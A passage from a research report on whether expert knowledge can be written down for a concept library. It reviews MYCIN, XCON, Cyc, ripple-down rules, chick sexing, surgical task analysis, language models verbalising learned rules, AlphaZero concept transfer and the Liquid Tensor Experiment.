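| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
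| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80. With only ten cases, this is evidence that it was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case, four judges rejected MYCIN's prescription of penicillin because they would have added a second drug, while the other four had prescribed penicillin themselves. Even so, a few hundred written rules captured enough expert judgement to match specialists in treating these infections.

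MYCIN's task suited written rules because it involved choosing once from a fixed list of 120 organisms, based on a summary. Somebody else had already examined the patient, decided which findings to record and put them into words.

Doctors never used MYCIN on the wards. The team had planned a trial there but never ran it, and retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978. Doctors usually had to type 50 or 60 answers per consultation, and the number grew as the team added rules. They also had to type in data that another computer in the same building already held, and they couldn't enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. The team observed that doctors would rather phone a specialist. A concept library could fail in the same way if each good new entry made every consultation longer.

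The rules were also poor teaching material. The team built a tutoring program, GUIDON, assuming that knowledge good enough to solve problems would be good enough to teach from, and found that it wasn't. An expert may connect a symptom to a diagnosis through two intermediate facts, but a rule can skip them and still produce the right diagnosis. Similarly, a program can follow a rule against giving tetracycline to young children without any record that the drug stains growing teeth. A student who doesn't know the reason will find the rule harder to remember and can't tell when an exception might be justified. A library for the inspectors in Christiano's scheme would therefore need to include the intermediate facts.

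### XCON and the price of staying current

XCON, first called R1, was a commercial success. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how it took a customer's order for a VAX-11 computer, added or replaced parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the VAX-11, used XCON regularly from January 1980. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, Digital had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. It was estimated to save $25 million a year, though such estimates are hard to verify because they depend on a guess at what the company would otherwise have spent.

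The first version of XCON had about 750 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which is roughly 12 rules every working day. Digital needed its own staff, trained in drawing out and encoding knowledge, to correct and extend the system the university had delivered, and it eventually had to pay for expensive rewriting.

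Many of these changes were unavoidable, because a company that sells new components needs new rules for connecting them. If half the rules change each year and every rule is equally likely to change, only one in eight will be untouched after three years. A definition of the derivative should last indefinitely. The work needed to keep a library current depends mostly on how quickly its subject changes, and research methods in an active field may change at a rate closer to that of computer parts than that of calculus.

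Digital could sustain the upkeep because it used the same rules on thousands of orders and because the problem had clear limits. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the high expectations of the time with real projects and found that success often came from a narrow focus.

### Cyc and the missing common sense

Douglas Lenat thought narrowness was the weakness of expert systems. MYCIN's team, for example, had to add a rule that male patients are not pregnant, to stop the program from pursuing pointless questions. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted this.

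In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He estimated that there were a million more statements like these, and pointed out that they are unlikely to appear even in children's books because everyone takes them for granted. Collins's relational knowledge also goes unsaid, but its readers lack it, whereas human readers already have common sense and it has to be written down only for machines.

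Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading once it had enough common sense. According to Liu's *Cyc*, it never did. Liu reports that the project took 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. On these figures, a rule cost less than $7 on average, and each person added about 60 per working day. Rules written individually may have cost more than this if others were added in bulk, but the average suggests that the cost of writing each rule was not what made Cyc so expensive. Cyc ended up with far more rules than Lenat first expected, and they did not produce the ability he hoped for.

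Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one in which Cyc flagged a possible case of insider trading, after working out from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other and so probably knew each other. But even after thirty years of encoding common sense, the company behind Cyc still had to interview specialists and read the customer's documents for each new application.

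It is hard to tell how strongly Cyc counts against Lenat's idea. Liu complains that the company's secrecy left outsiders little chance to test what the system could do. Wolfram (2023) never managed to use Cyc himself, but in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* he considers it a magnificent experiment in how far logic can go in capturing the world.

### Whether experts have rules to report

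Lenat's critics thought he was adding the wrong kind of knowledge. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts don't follow rules. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986) describes five stages of learning a skill, from novice to expert. Novices apply rules, but experts respond immediately to a situation as a whole. An engineer who presses an expert for rules will therefore get the kind that beginners use. Hubert Dreyfus later suggested that expertise may consist of a massive number of special cases, in which case extracting it would never end (*Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, 1998).

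Dreyfus applied this to medicine and claimed that no rule-based system could capture medical expertise. The meningitis trial counts against that claim, because MYCIN matched specialists on hard cases. Even if specialists don't think in rules, a system that follows rules can reach equally good answers. The Dreyfus brothers could reply that the trial tested only the part of a doctor's work that most resembles following rules, which is choosing a drug from a written summary.

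In 1985 Collins, Green and Draper made much the same point but drew a milder conclusion. They argued that expert systems work because their users supply the knowledge the program lacks. A doctor consulting MYCIN must know how to take a sample, whether a stain looks gram-negative, and when a recommendation is absurd. Collins didn't consider this a fatal flaw, since a tool for experts can be very useful. But it means an expert system's success shows what the rules and the user can do together. The amniotic fluid example shows what can happen when the user stops supplying common sense.

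Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who had maintained a medical expert system for years, argued instead that when engineers ask an expert for a rule, the expert makes up a justification that fits the case at hand rather than recalling a rule. A doctor who says "it can't be that, because the patient is on medication" is explaining why this conclusion is better than some particular alternative. If the engineer stores the remark as a general rule, it will go wrong in cases the doctor wasn't thinking about. This would explain why the MYCIN team's experts started with rules that were too general and did much better when they could criticise an actual case.

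### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's diagnosis led to a different way of building systems. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, noted that acquiring and maintaining knowledge were still major problems even in interpreting laboratory results, where medical expert systems seemed to have been most successful. Their method uses each piece of knowledge only in the context in which the expert gave it.

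Suppose a laboratory's system has one rule, which is that a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone suggests an underactive thyroid. The system also stores the case that led to the rule, a 50-year-old woman on no medication. A new patient has a high level too, but already takes thyroid tablets, so the pathologist rejects the system's comment and writes that the dose may be too low. The system lists the ways in which the two patients differ, and the pathologist picks the one that matters, the tablets. The system then attaches the correction beneath the rule that gave the wrong answer. After a similar correction for a newborn baby, whose level is normally high on the first day, the rules look like this:

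- If the hormone level is high, comment "suggests an underactive thyroid".
  - Except if the patient takes thyroid tablets: "the dose may be too low".
  - Except if the patient is one day old: "repeat the test in a few days".

The system considers an exception only after the rule above it has applied, so a correction can't affect patients whom that rule never covered. The woman on no medication also keeps her original comment, because the pathologist had to choose a condition that isn't true of her. This removes much of the work of checking how rules interact, and the expert can make corrections without an engineer.

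PEIRS, a system that added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, was the best-known field test. Compton and his colleagues reported that pathologists added most of the rules themselves while the system was in daily use. It grew to about 2,000 rules in roughly four years, and each rule reportedly took a few minutes to add. At three minutes each, 2,000 rules would take only 100 hours. But PEIRS had no comparison group, and *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* points out that tools of this kind still needed an experiment to show how effective they were.

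The method also leaves out the general facts that a concept library is supposed to provide. If thyroid tablets matter in ten parts of the tree, an expert may have to notice and correct ten errors, and nobody writes down the fact that explains them all. A reader also can't interpret an exception without reading every rule above it. The pathologist could correct PEIRS only because they could recognise a bad comment, which newcomers to a field can't do. A library could still borrow the practice of keeping each correction with the case that prompted it, as the near miss in the sample entry does.

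### The case for trained weights

A system can learn from experts' past decisions and actions even when the experts can't explain what they know. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe an early split in AI research between a school that represented the world in symbols and reasoned about it with logic, and one that simulated networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s came from the first school, and today's language models come from the second.

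Training avoids much of the work of writing knowledge down. A network that learns to diagnose from scans doesn't need a radiologist who can explain how to spot a tumour. It doesn't need a fixed vocabulary either, so a useful distinction that nobody has named can still affect its answers. Because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the total error, engineers don't have to find rules that interfere with each other. If expertise is a massive number of special cases, a network with billions of weights can store a great many of them.

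Language models can usually explain what happens to a table when someone cuts it in half. Lenat was probably right that people seldom publish such common-sense statements, but they publish enough text that depends on them for a model to learn them. Since Cyc took 2,000 person-years, this result makes it hard to argue that people should write common sense down by hand.

Knowledge in a trained network is harder to inspect and correct than written rules. MYCIN stored the author, date, justification and references for each rule. A doctor who doubted a recommendation could trace it to the rules behind it, and a bad rule could be deleted. In a trained network, there is usually no single place where a mistake is stored. Its developers can retrain it on corrected examples, but then they have to test whether the mistake is gone and whether anything else has changed. The reason a network gives for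 an answer can also have played no part in producing it, whereas MYCIN's explanations came from its record of the rules it had used.

Writing knowledge down doesn't always make it easy to inspect, though. At ten seconds per rule, one person would need about 42 working years to read Cyc's 30 million rules. A doctor who found the 0.9 in MYCIN's bacteroides rule couldn't tell how much of it reflected the likelihood of the infection and how much reflected the danger of missing it. The main advantage of MYCIN's rules was that each conclusion depended on a chain of rules short enough to read. A language model that consults a library loses this advantage if it reads an entry but then answers from its weights.

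### When language models write and read the entries

A concept library for language models would have very different writers and readers from the expert systems of the 1980s, so some of the four costs should change much more than others.

Language models should reduce the work of fitting knowledge to a notation the most. They can read ordinary prose, so a writer doesn't have to force definitions, causes and correlations into one kind of rule, or state common knowledge such as the fact that men don't get pregnant. The MYCIN team considered a program that would collect rules from journal articles, but concluded that preparing the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules. A present-day model can read the articles as they are. However, MYCIN could reject a badly formed rule as soon as someone typed it in, and prose has no equivalent automatic check for vagueness.

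Knowledge should be easier to elicit in one respect when the writer is a model. Experts had less time to spare as their fields grew more complex, but a model can answer the same question a thousand times and compare its solutions to a thousand cases. If Compton and Jansen are right about people, however, a model may also produce justifications after the fact, and asking more often would then only produce more of them. Repeated questioning also doesn't help with knowledge that exists only in a human expert's habits.

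Each check for interactions between entries should take less labour, because models can rerun old cases far faster than an engineer and an expert could. But the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the library. A collection of 6,200 entries contains about 19 million pairs, and thousands more entries can be written with little effort. MYCIN also combined its rules by a fixed formula, so the same facts always gave the same answer. A language model has no such formula for applying two paragraphs to a case, and may apply them differently the next time.

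Keeping entries current is the work that models are likely to change least. A model can draft a revision in seconds, but someone or something first has to notice that the old entry is wrong. Digital's engineers could tell from the company's product plans which rules would soon be out of date. A research field has no such plans, and a model can't revise an entry to reflect a discovery it hasn't come across.

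## Can experts and models put what they know into words?

A concept library can hold only what someone has managed to state, so the four views differ first on how much experts and models can state. Christiano's view implies that the right questions and enough effort should produce words that let many strangers together match the expert. Anyone who follows Polanyi should expect a gap between the strangers and the expert to remain, however good the questions are. People who stress cost expect the gap to shrink, but only with skilled interviewers and several experts for each task. If knowledge is best left in trained weights, a formula or network fitted to an expert's decisions should do better than anything the expert says.

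An attempt to draw out what experts know can end in three ways: someone states what the experts had left unsaid, people pass it on by example though nobody has found the words, or neither method recovers it. The last two are always provisional, because a better question could still change the result.

### One minute of instruction in chick sexing

Hatcheries separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, and spend less than a second looking at each one. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

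Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to fit the skill of telling male chicks from female onto one sheet of paper. Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over 18 published pictures of chicks' genitals, nine male and nine female, without finding the difference. The researchers asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part that mattered in each picture. By comparing the circled areas, they found a rule for what to look for there. A bump the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead, was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the contrast.

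Their instruction sheet explained where to find the bead and included a few sketches. It compared the male shape to a ball or watermelon and one female shape to an upside-down pine tree. Reading it took about a minute. The researchers had 36 students and faculty members with no experience sort the pictures twice, and gave about half of them the sheet between the two tests. They didn't tell anyone which answers were right. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, sorted the same pictures once.

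| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The novices also started to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it.

This is a clear case of knowledge that people could state but hadn't. The professionals had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, and none recalled seeing such a diagram in training. Biederman had 18 labelled examples for years but learned nothing from them until someone showed him where to look, which suggests that examples don't always teach perception better than words.

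However, the researchers found the rule by studying the same 18 pictures they later used in the test, so the 84% may overstate how well it works on new chicks. The instructed and uninstructed novices also came from different universities. The pictures put the professionals at a disadvantage, because most showed rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live bird can press on the bead to bring out its shape. Biederman and Shiffrar thought their novices were highly unlikely to match professionals at work.

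The pay at one hatchery in the 1960s shows how much skill the sheet leaves out. Sexers earned 1 cent for each correct bird and lost 35 cents for each error, so they had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything. If the 18 types were as common as they are in real flocks, the instructed novices would have been right about 90% of the time and lost almost 3 cents per bird.

Chick sexers estimated that they reached 95% accuracy in two or three months but needed an average of 3.3 years to reach their best. They spent much of the later period learning extremely rare types, in which the bead's shape is not apparent. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of these types could speed up the learning but didn't test one.

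They also suggested that a short written rule should work when it relies on a difference that holds from almost any angle, such as rounded against flat. People see such differences easily but are poor at judging degrees of curvature or length. In one set of seven tanks, all the Warsaw Pact models and no others had turrets with a completely rounded rear, a rule that a reader can apply at once. Rules that combine several features are much harder to learn. Where no simple contrast exists, people may have to compare each case with remembered examples.

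### Steps that surgeons leave out

Surgeons leave out a great deal when they describe an operation. The usual explanation is that years of practice make the steps automatic, so surgeons no longer notice taking them. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering these steps, mostly through structured interviews. The interviewer asks about the goal, the equipment, each action and each decision, including what would make the expert choose differently.

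*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) counted what three experts omitted when they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. The researchers interviewed the same experts and three other surgeons and drew up a full list of 46 steps. While teaching, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

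In the interviews, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps without prompting and 31 with it, which still left out 15. If each surgeon had an independent 66% chance of mentioning any step, three together would cover 96% of the list. The true figure is probably lower because surgeons are likely to overlook many of the same steps, but this is still a good reason to interview more than one. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a review, found that all seven studies that reported their interview method had interviewed more than one expert. Three of them then had the experts revise successive drafts until they agreed.

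This evidence fits well with the view that tacit knowledge can be put into words but takes a lot of work to extract. Surgeons could describe the missing steps, but collecting them took trained interviewers, several surgeons and repeated revision. The evidence bears much less on Polanyi's claim, because the list contains only what some surgeon managed to say. If nobody can describe how hard to press on the tissue, that knowledge never gets onto the list, and the researchers can't count it as missing.

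The recovered steps seem to help learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned medical students and junior surgeons to either a course based on interviews with six surgeons or the usual course. On a physical model of a patient, the 12 learners who took the interview-based course averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the 14 who took the usual course averaged 15.14. The two groups' scores on a knowledge test did not differ significantly.

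The scoring checklist favoured the new course, though, because it came from the same interviews as the teaching material. One of the interviewed surgeons also taught the new course, while the other instructor had seen none of the material. A fairer test would measure something the interviews didn't define, such as how quickly and reliably learners get air into the lungs.

Other work supports this. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found an average benefit of 0.871 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner would score higher than about 81% of the comparison group. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* attributed more of the benefit to the specific content the interviews produced than to how designers arranged the lessons, which suggests that a library entry's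 content matters more than its format.

### Formulas drawn from clinicians' decisions

An outsider can sometimes write down an expert's policy without asking the expert to explain it. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. Each clinician had used a patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire to judge how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient looked. Goldberg fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the scores, to each clinician's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

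Goldberg compared the formulas' and the clinicians' judgments with the diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated for 25 of the 29 clinicians. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians. When he fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

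An equation he took from earlier research explains how a copy can beat the original:

clinician's accuracy = *G·Rₑ·Rₛ* + *C*·√(1 − *Rₑ*²)·√(1 − *Rₛ*²)

formula's accuracy = *G·Rₑ*

Here *Rₑ* is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and *Rₛ* is how well a linear formula predicts the clinician's judgments. *G* measures how closely those two formulas agree. *C* measures whether the clinician's departures from their own formula match the best formula's errors, so it is a sign of insight that no linear formula captures.

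The averages were *Rₑ* = 0.46, *Rₛ* = 0.77, *G* = 0.68 and *C* = 0.08. These give a first term of about 0.24 for the clinician, against 0.31 for the formula. Clinicians lose about 0.07 by not following their own formula exactly, and their extra insight adds back only about 0.05. Much of the loss comes from inconsistency, since a tired or distracted clinician may rate the same scores differently on another day.

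The clinicians' account of their skill would have misled anyone writing a library. They believed that complicated patterns across the scores distinguished the two kinds of patient. Yet a simple formula that adds three scores and subtracts two others, all with equal weight, gave a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the most accurate clinician. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* discusses using the same kind of weighting to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

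As a group, however, the clinicians did know something that a weighted sum missed. When Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings for each patient, much of the inconsistency cancelled out, and the average reached 0.35, while a linear formula fitted to it reached only 0.33. A later analysis of the same data, *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, fitted the ratings better with formulas that also used the scatter of each patient's scores, so at least some of what the linear formula missed could be written as another formula.

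These formulas reproduce people's decisions better than they reveal the reasons for them. Goldberg describes an experiment in which people learned to classify objects by size, shape and colour. The experimenters' rule depended on combinations of these features, so it was not linear. One person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the right ones, yet a linear formula fitted to those answers reached 0.89. A worker could still use such a formula to decide a case, but it would mislead an inspector who took it for an explanation.

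### Models that state a rule they have learned

With language models, researchers can choose a rule in advance, train or prompt the model with examples of it, and check whether the model can state the rule. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) did this with simple rules for sorting texts. They asked a model to explain a rule only if it sorted texts well by that rule, including texts unlike its examples. In one test, GPT-3 completely failed to state seven of the ten rules, even after further training on correct explanations. Models varied greatly in how often they stated the rule, and the rate rose sharply from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

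A learner's failure to state its rule is weak evidence that nobody can state it. GPT-3 couldn't state the rules, much like the skilled person Polanyi describes who can't say how they do something. But the researchers had written the rules to be easy to put into words, and a later model did much better.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models had to piece a fact together from hints scattered across their training documents. One model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. Models trained only on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that linked them and calculate its inverse. They did this without examples in the prompt or writing out any reasoning first.

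These results support Christiano's side more than Polanyi's, since nobody had put the answer into words in the training data. But English already has the words "Paris" and "biased", and a simple function has a standard notation, so the models only had to find the right description among concepts that people already share, rather than explain a distinction that nobody had named. Both studies are two years old, so they are weak evidence of how often current models succeed.

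### New words for a model's concepts

A more recent method gives the model a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) start with texts that exhibit a concept, such as flattery. They add one word to the model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They can then use the word in an instruction to control the concept. This worked for flattery, incorrect answers, text length and some more complex concepts.

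The researchers then ask the model what the word means. For a word they had trained on incorrect answers, one model's description began "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test a description, they put it into a model's prompt in place of the new word and measure whether it has the same effect. This is much better than judging whether a description sounds right, and it works even if nobody knows the correct answer in advance. As in imitative generalisation, they judge a text by what a reader can do with it.

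Hewitt and colleagues found what they call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to people but make models behave in a similar way. A concept library written for models might work well for model calls if it relied on these words, but still be useless to a human inspector. An editor should therefore accept a description as a definition only if it also works for people and for models with different training.

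The new word is closer to showing the concept than to stating it, because a set of examples produced the word and its meaning is in numbers that fit one particular model. The knowledge could be put into words if the description controls the concept as well as the word does. If the word works and no description does, the researchers can pass the concept on to that model by examples but can't yet define it.

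Some of what a model represents may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a model to describe its internal activity, and the descriptions left part of that activity unexplained. But some of the unexplained activity may be noise or have no effect on what the model does, so it does not measure how much of the model's knowledge is impossible to describe.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

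AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. Players already have words for those concepts. It is harder to find out whether people can learn concepts that AlphaZero has and they don't.

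Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts in several steps:

1. They looked for directions in the program's internal numbers that might represent a concept.
2. They kept a direction only if they could teach the concept to another AI program.
3. They discarded it unless it contained information missing from human games.
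4. They chose positions that showed the concept clearly, and used them as puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles, studied others alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new ones. All four did better after studying. Players this strong were probably not just catching up on standard chess knowledge.

The researchers taught the grandmasters through examples and gave them no definitions. According to an earlier version of the work, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), they deliberately avoided the need for a language shared by people and the program. The study therefore shows that people can learn from AlphaZero without a definition, but not that a definition would have failed.

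Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and comparing scores before and after can't separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play. Players might also have improved if they had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

The result is encouraging for a library because a skilled reader may learn from an entry made of worked cases, even when nobody knows how to write the definition. But these readers had decades of chess experience, and an overseer without it may not be able to tell what the cases teach.

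### Sorting the tasks, and settling the disputed ones

The clearest examples of knowledge that can be put into words are the steps of a procedure, visual distinctions that rest on one simple contrast, and facts or functions for which a language already exists. Collins's laser builders could also put their knowledge into words once somebody had noticed that the length of a wire mattered. In these cases, the knowledge had gone unstated because nobody had asked about it or because the person asked had stopped noticing it.

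AlphaZero's concepts, how to recognise the rarest types of chick, and how much grease to put on Collins's thread may be knowledge that people can show but not put into words. Barnes expected the same to be true of dog breeds. This is uncertain because researchers have rarely compared examples with a serious attempt at a definition.

A direct test would divide learners into three groups. One would read the best available text, another would study labelled examples, and the third would practise on unrelated examples for the same length of time. All three would then be tested on new cases that the writers had not used. The writers would see the readers' mistakes, revise the text and try it on new readers, for several rounds. If the text group's scores kept rising towards those of the examples group, that would support the view that tacit knowledge can be written down with enough effort, and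 the number of rounds would give an idea of how much effort it takes. If the scores levelled off well below those of the examples group despite good writers, that would be the best evidence so far for Polanyi's view.

For chess, this would take many more than four players. To distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one, researchers would need roughly 390 answers from each group, even if every answer were independent. The four grandmasters saw at most 192 puzzles between them. Strong players who have never been world champions are easier to recruit, but they may lack other concepts needed to solve the puzzles.

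Few cases clearly belong under the third outcome, because an experiment can show only that particular texts and examples failed. Such a failure would be more informative if a network trained on an expert's past decisions could predict the expert's decisions on new cases, while people who had read the best text and examples still couldn't. The record of decisions would then contain the knowledge, and the difficulty would be getting it to people.

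If the network fails as well, the record may leave out something the expert used, such as how a chick's bead moves under the thumb, or the expert may be inconsistent. Researchers can check for inconsistency by asking the expert to judge some of the old cases again, mixed in with new ones. When the expert's two answers to the same case differ for no reason, there is no rule behind the difference to write down.

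## Can a reader who is given the words do what the writer could do?

A concept library helps only if other people or models can use the words in it. Christiano's view implies that readers should gain most of the writer's ability. Ryle's argument about rules for applying rules suggests that how much they gain will depend heavily on what they can already do. The novices who learned to sex chicks from one sheet did well, but they had to learn only one contrast.

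### Passing a concept on in words

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, compared learning from words with learning from examples. They recruited 224 people online and paired them. In each round, the teacher clicked on 50 pictures of creatures to find out which belonged to a made-up species, defined by a rule such as "no wings" or "purple petals or thorns". The teacher then explained the species to the student in a chatroom, and both sorted 50 new pictures with the chat hidden.

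Across 50 such rules, students were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, although the students had never seen a labelled example. The chat took about 57 seconds less than studying the pictures, but the teachers spent some of their time clicking.

Students picked up their teachers' mistakes as well. On average, a student disagreed with their own teacher about 11.1 of the 50 new pictures, and with a different teacher of the same rule about 13.5. When a student did much worse than the teacher, the teacher had often not used the obvious word. For example, one teacher described bugs without wings as "like a worm".

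This is good evidence that words can pass on a rule when its parts already have familiar names. But the students could ask questions, which someone reading a library entry usually can't do, and the pairs exchanged more follow-up messages (1,751) than unprompted explanations (1,012).

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) tested written messages without conversation. They used a transmission chain, in which each participant builds on what the previous one left. Ten chains of eight people played ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game, then edited the message they had inherited and passed it on. In the first five generations, the median session, including reading and writing, took 47 minutes, or less than five minutes per game. These players were therefore almost exactly the kind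 of short-context reasoners this report considers.

The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more on average. In most games, the chains got as far as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly the same number of lives. The median message grew from two sentences to six. If one player did badly, the useful advice often survived, and the next player could do well again.

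Tessler and colleagues also found that concrete statements about how a game worked or what to do in it were associated with better results for the next player. Message length by itself was not, and neither were statements of ignorance.

This result supports Christiano, because a series of people with a few minutes each matched one person who had much longer. However, the solo players came from an earlier study with different pay, and might have played more carefully if they had been given fewer lives. The games were also simple enough to explain in about six sentences, and every reader could test the advice by playing. A worker who needs 30 definitions for one step has a much harder job.

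### Better wheels without better understanding

Scores can rise along a chain without anyone understanding more. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) gave French university students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Two factors determine its speed. The wheel is easier to spin when its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is away from the axle in the right direction.

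In 14 chains of five people, each student had five attempts. All but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds, without any explanation. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour to 145.7, out of a possible maximum of about 154. But when the students predicted which of two wheels would be faster, their average score out of ten was 4.60 at the start of the chains and 4.47 at the end.

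Students in another 14 chains could also write a theory for the next person, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, while 32 received one about a single factor and 18 received something irrelevant.

The one-factor theories narrowed what students tried. Those who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they seldom saw how an unbalanced one performed. They answered more questions correctly about the factor in their theory but fewer about the other. The narrowing had no overall effect on speed, and the evidence for it came from an exploratory analysis. Derex and colleagues expect more harm in problems with many factors, where understanding one is unlikely to make up for ignoring the rest.

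The wheel experiment weakens the evidence from each of the first two experiments in a different way. Tessler and colleagues measured success at the games, and the wheel experiment shows that success can improve without any improvement in understanding. Their messages must have contained something useful, since a new player received nothing else, but some of it may have been instructions that players followed without knowing why they worked. Chopra's students benefited from receiving the teacher's concept almost intact because the teachers had seen 50 labelled examples and had usually got it right. The students with wheels had five attempts, and most of the theories they passed on were incomplete or wrong, so a reader who understood such a theory perfectly would still learn its errors and gaps.

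Understanding may still have played a part. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin points out that the students didn't tinker at random and avoided changes that made the wheel worse in both respects.

A library could reduce the risk if writers recorded in each entry what they had tested and what they hadn't. A writer might note that moving all four weights inwards helped but that nobody has tried moving only one, which leaves the reader free to look further. Including the best wheels so far would also help a worker who only needs a fast one, but an inspector who has to understand why a design works would learn little from them.

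### Proving lemmas from a blueprint

Mathematicians have gone much further in working from definitions without understanding the whole. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he thought it might be his most important theorem to date. But he still had doubts, because he believed nobody else had dared to look at the details of the proof.

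The resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, used Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. The work was organised around a blueprint, a detailed written version of the proof with links to the Lean code. A typical project of this kind runs as follows:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the main theorem in Lean.
2. The organisers break the proof into lemmas (smaller results on the way to the theorem), state each one precisely, and draw a graph of which lemmas depend on which.
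3. A contributor chooses a lemma and proves it. They can use the lemmas it depends on even if nobody has proved those yet.
4. Lean checks the proof, and the graph shows what remains.

Contributors "don't need to understand the big picture", according to slides from the Topos Institute (2022), because Lean makes sure that everything fits together. By May 2021 the team had checked the intermediate result that worried Scholze most, with only minor corrections. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced the finished proof in July 2022. De Moura (2025), who created Lean, reports that the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

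This is the best evidence so far for Christiano's claim that people can divide a formal theory among themselves. It also led to corrections, and Scholze said one of them fixed precisely the kind of oversight he had been worried about.

However, the people who wrote the definitions understood a great deal. Johan Commelin, the project's leader, says in *liquid tensor experiment* (2021) that he worked with Adam Topaz and Kevin Buzzard on putting the target statement into Lean. All three are research mathematicians, and their main source was Scholze's lecture notes. The Lean community's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* states the theorem in terms of profinite sets, *p*-Banach spaces and condensed abelian groups. Somebody had to know what each of these meant before a contributor could work on a lemma about them.

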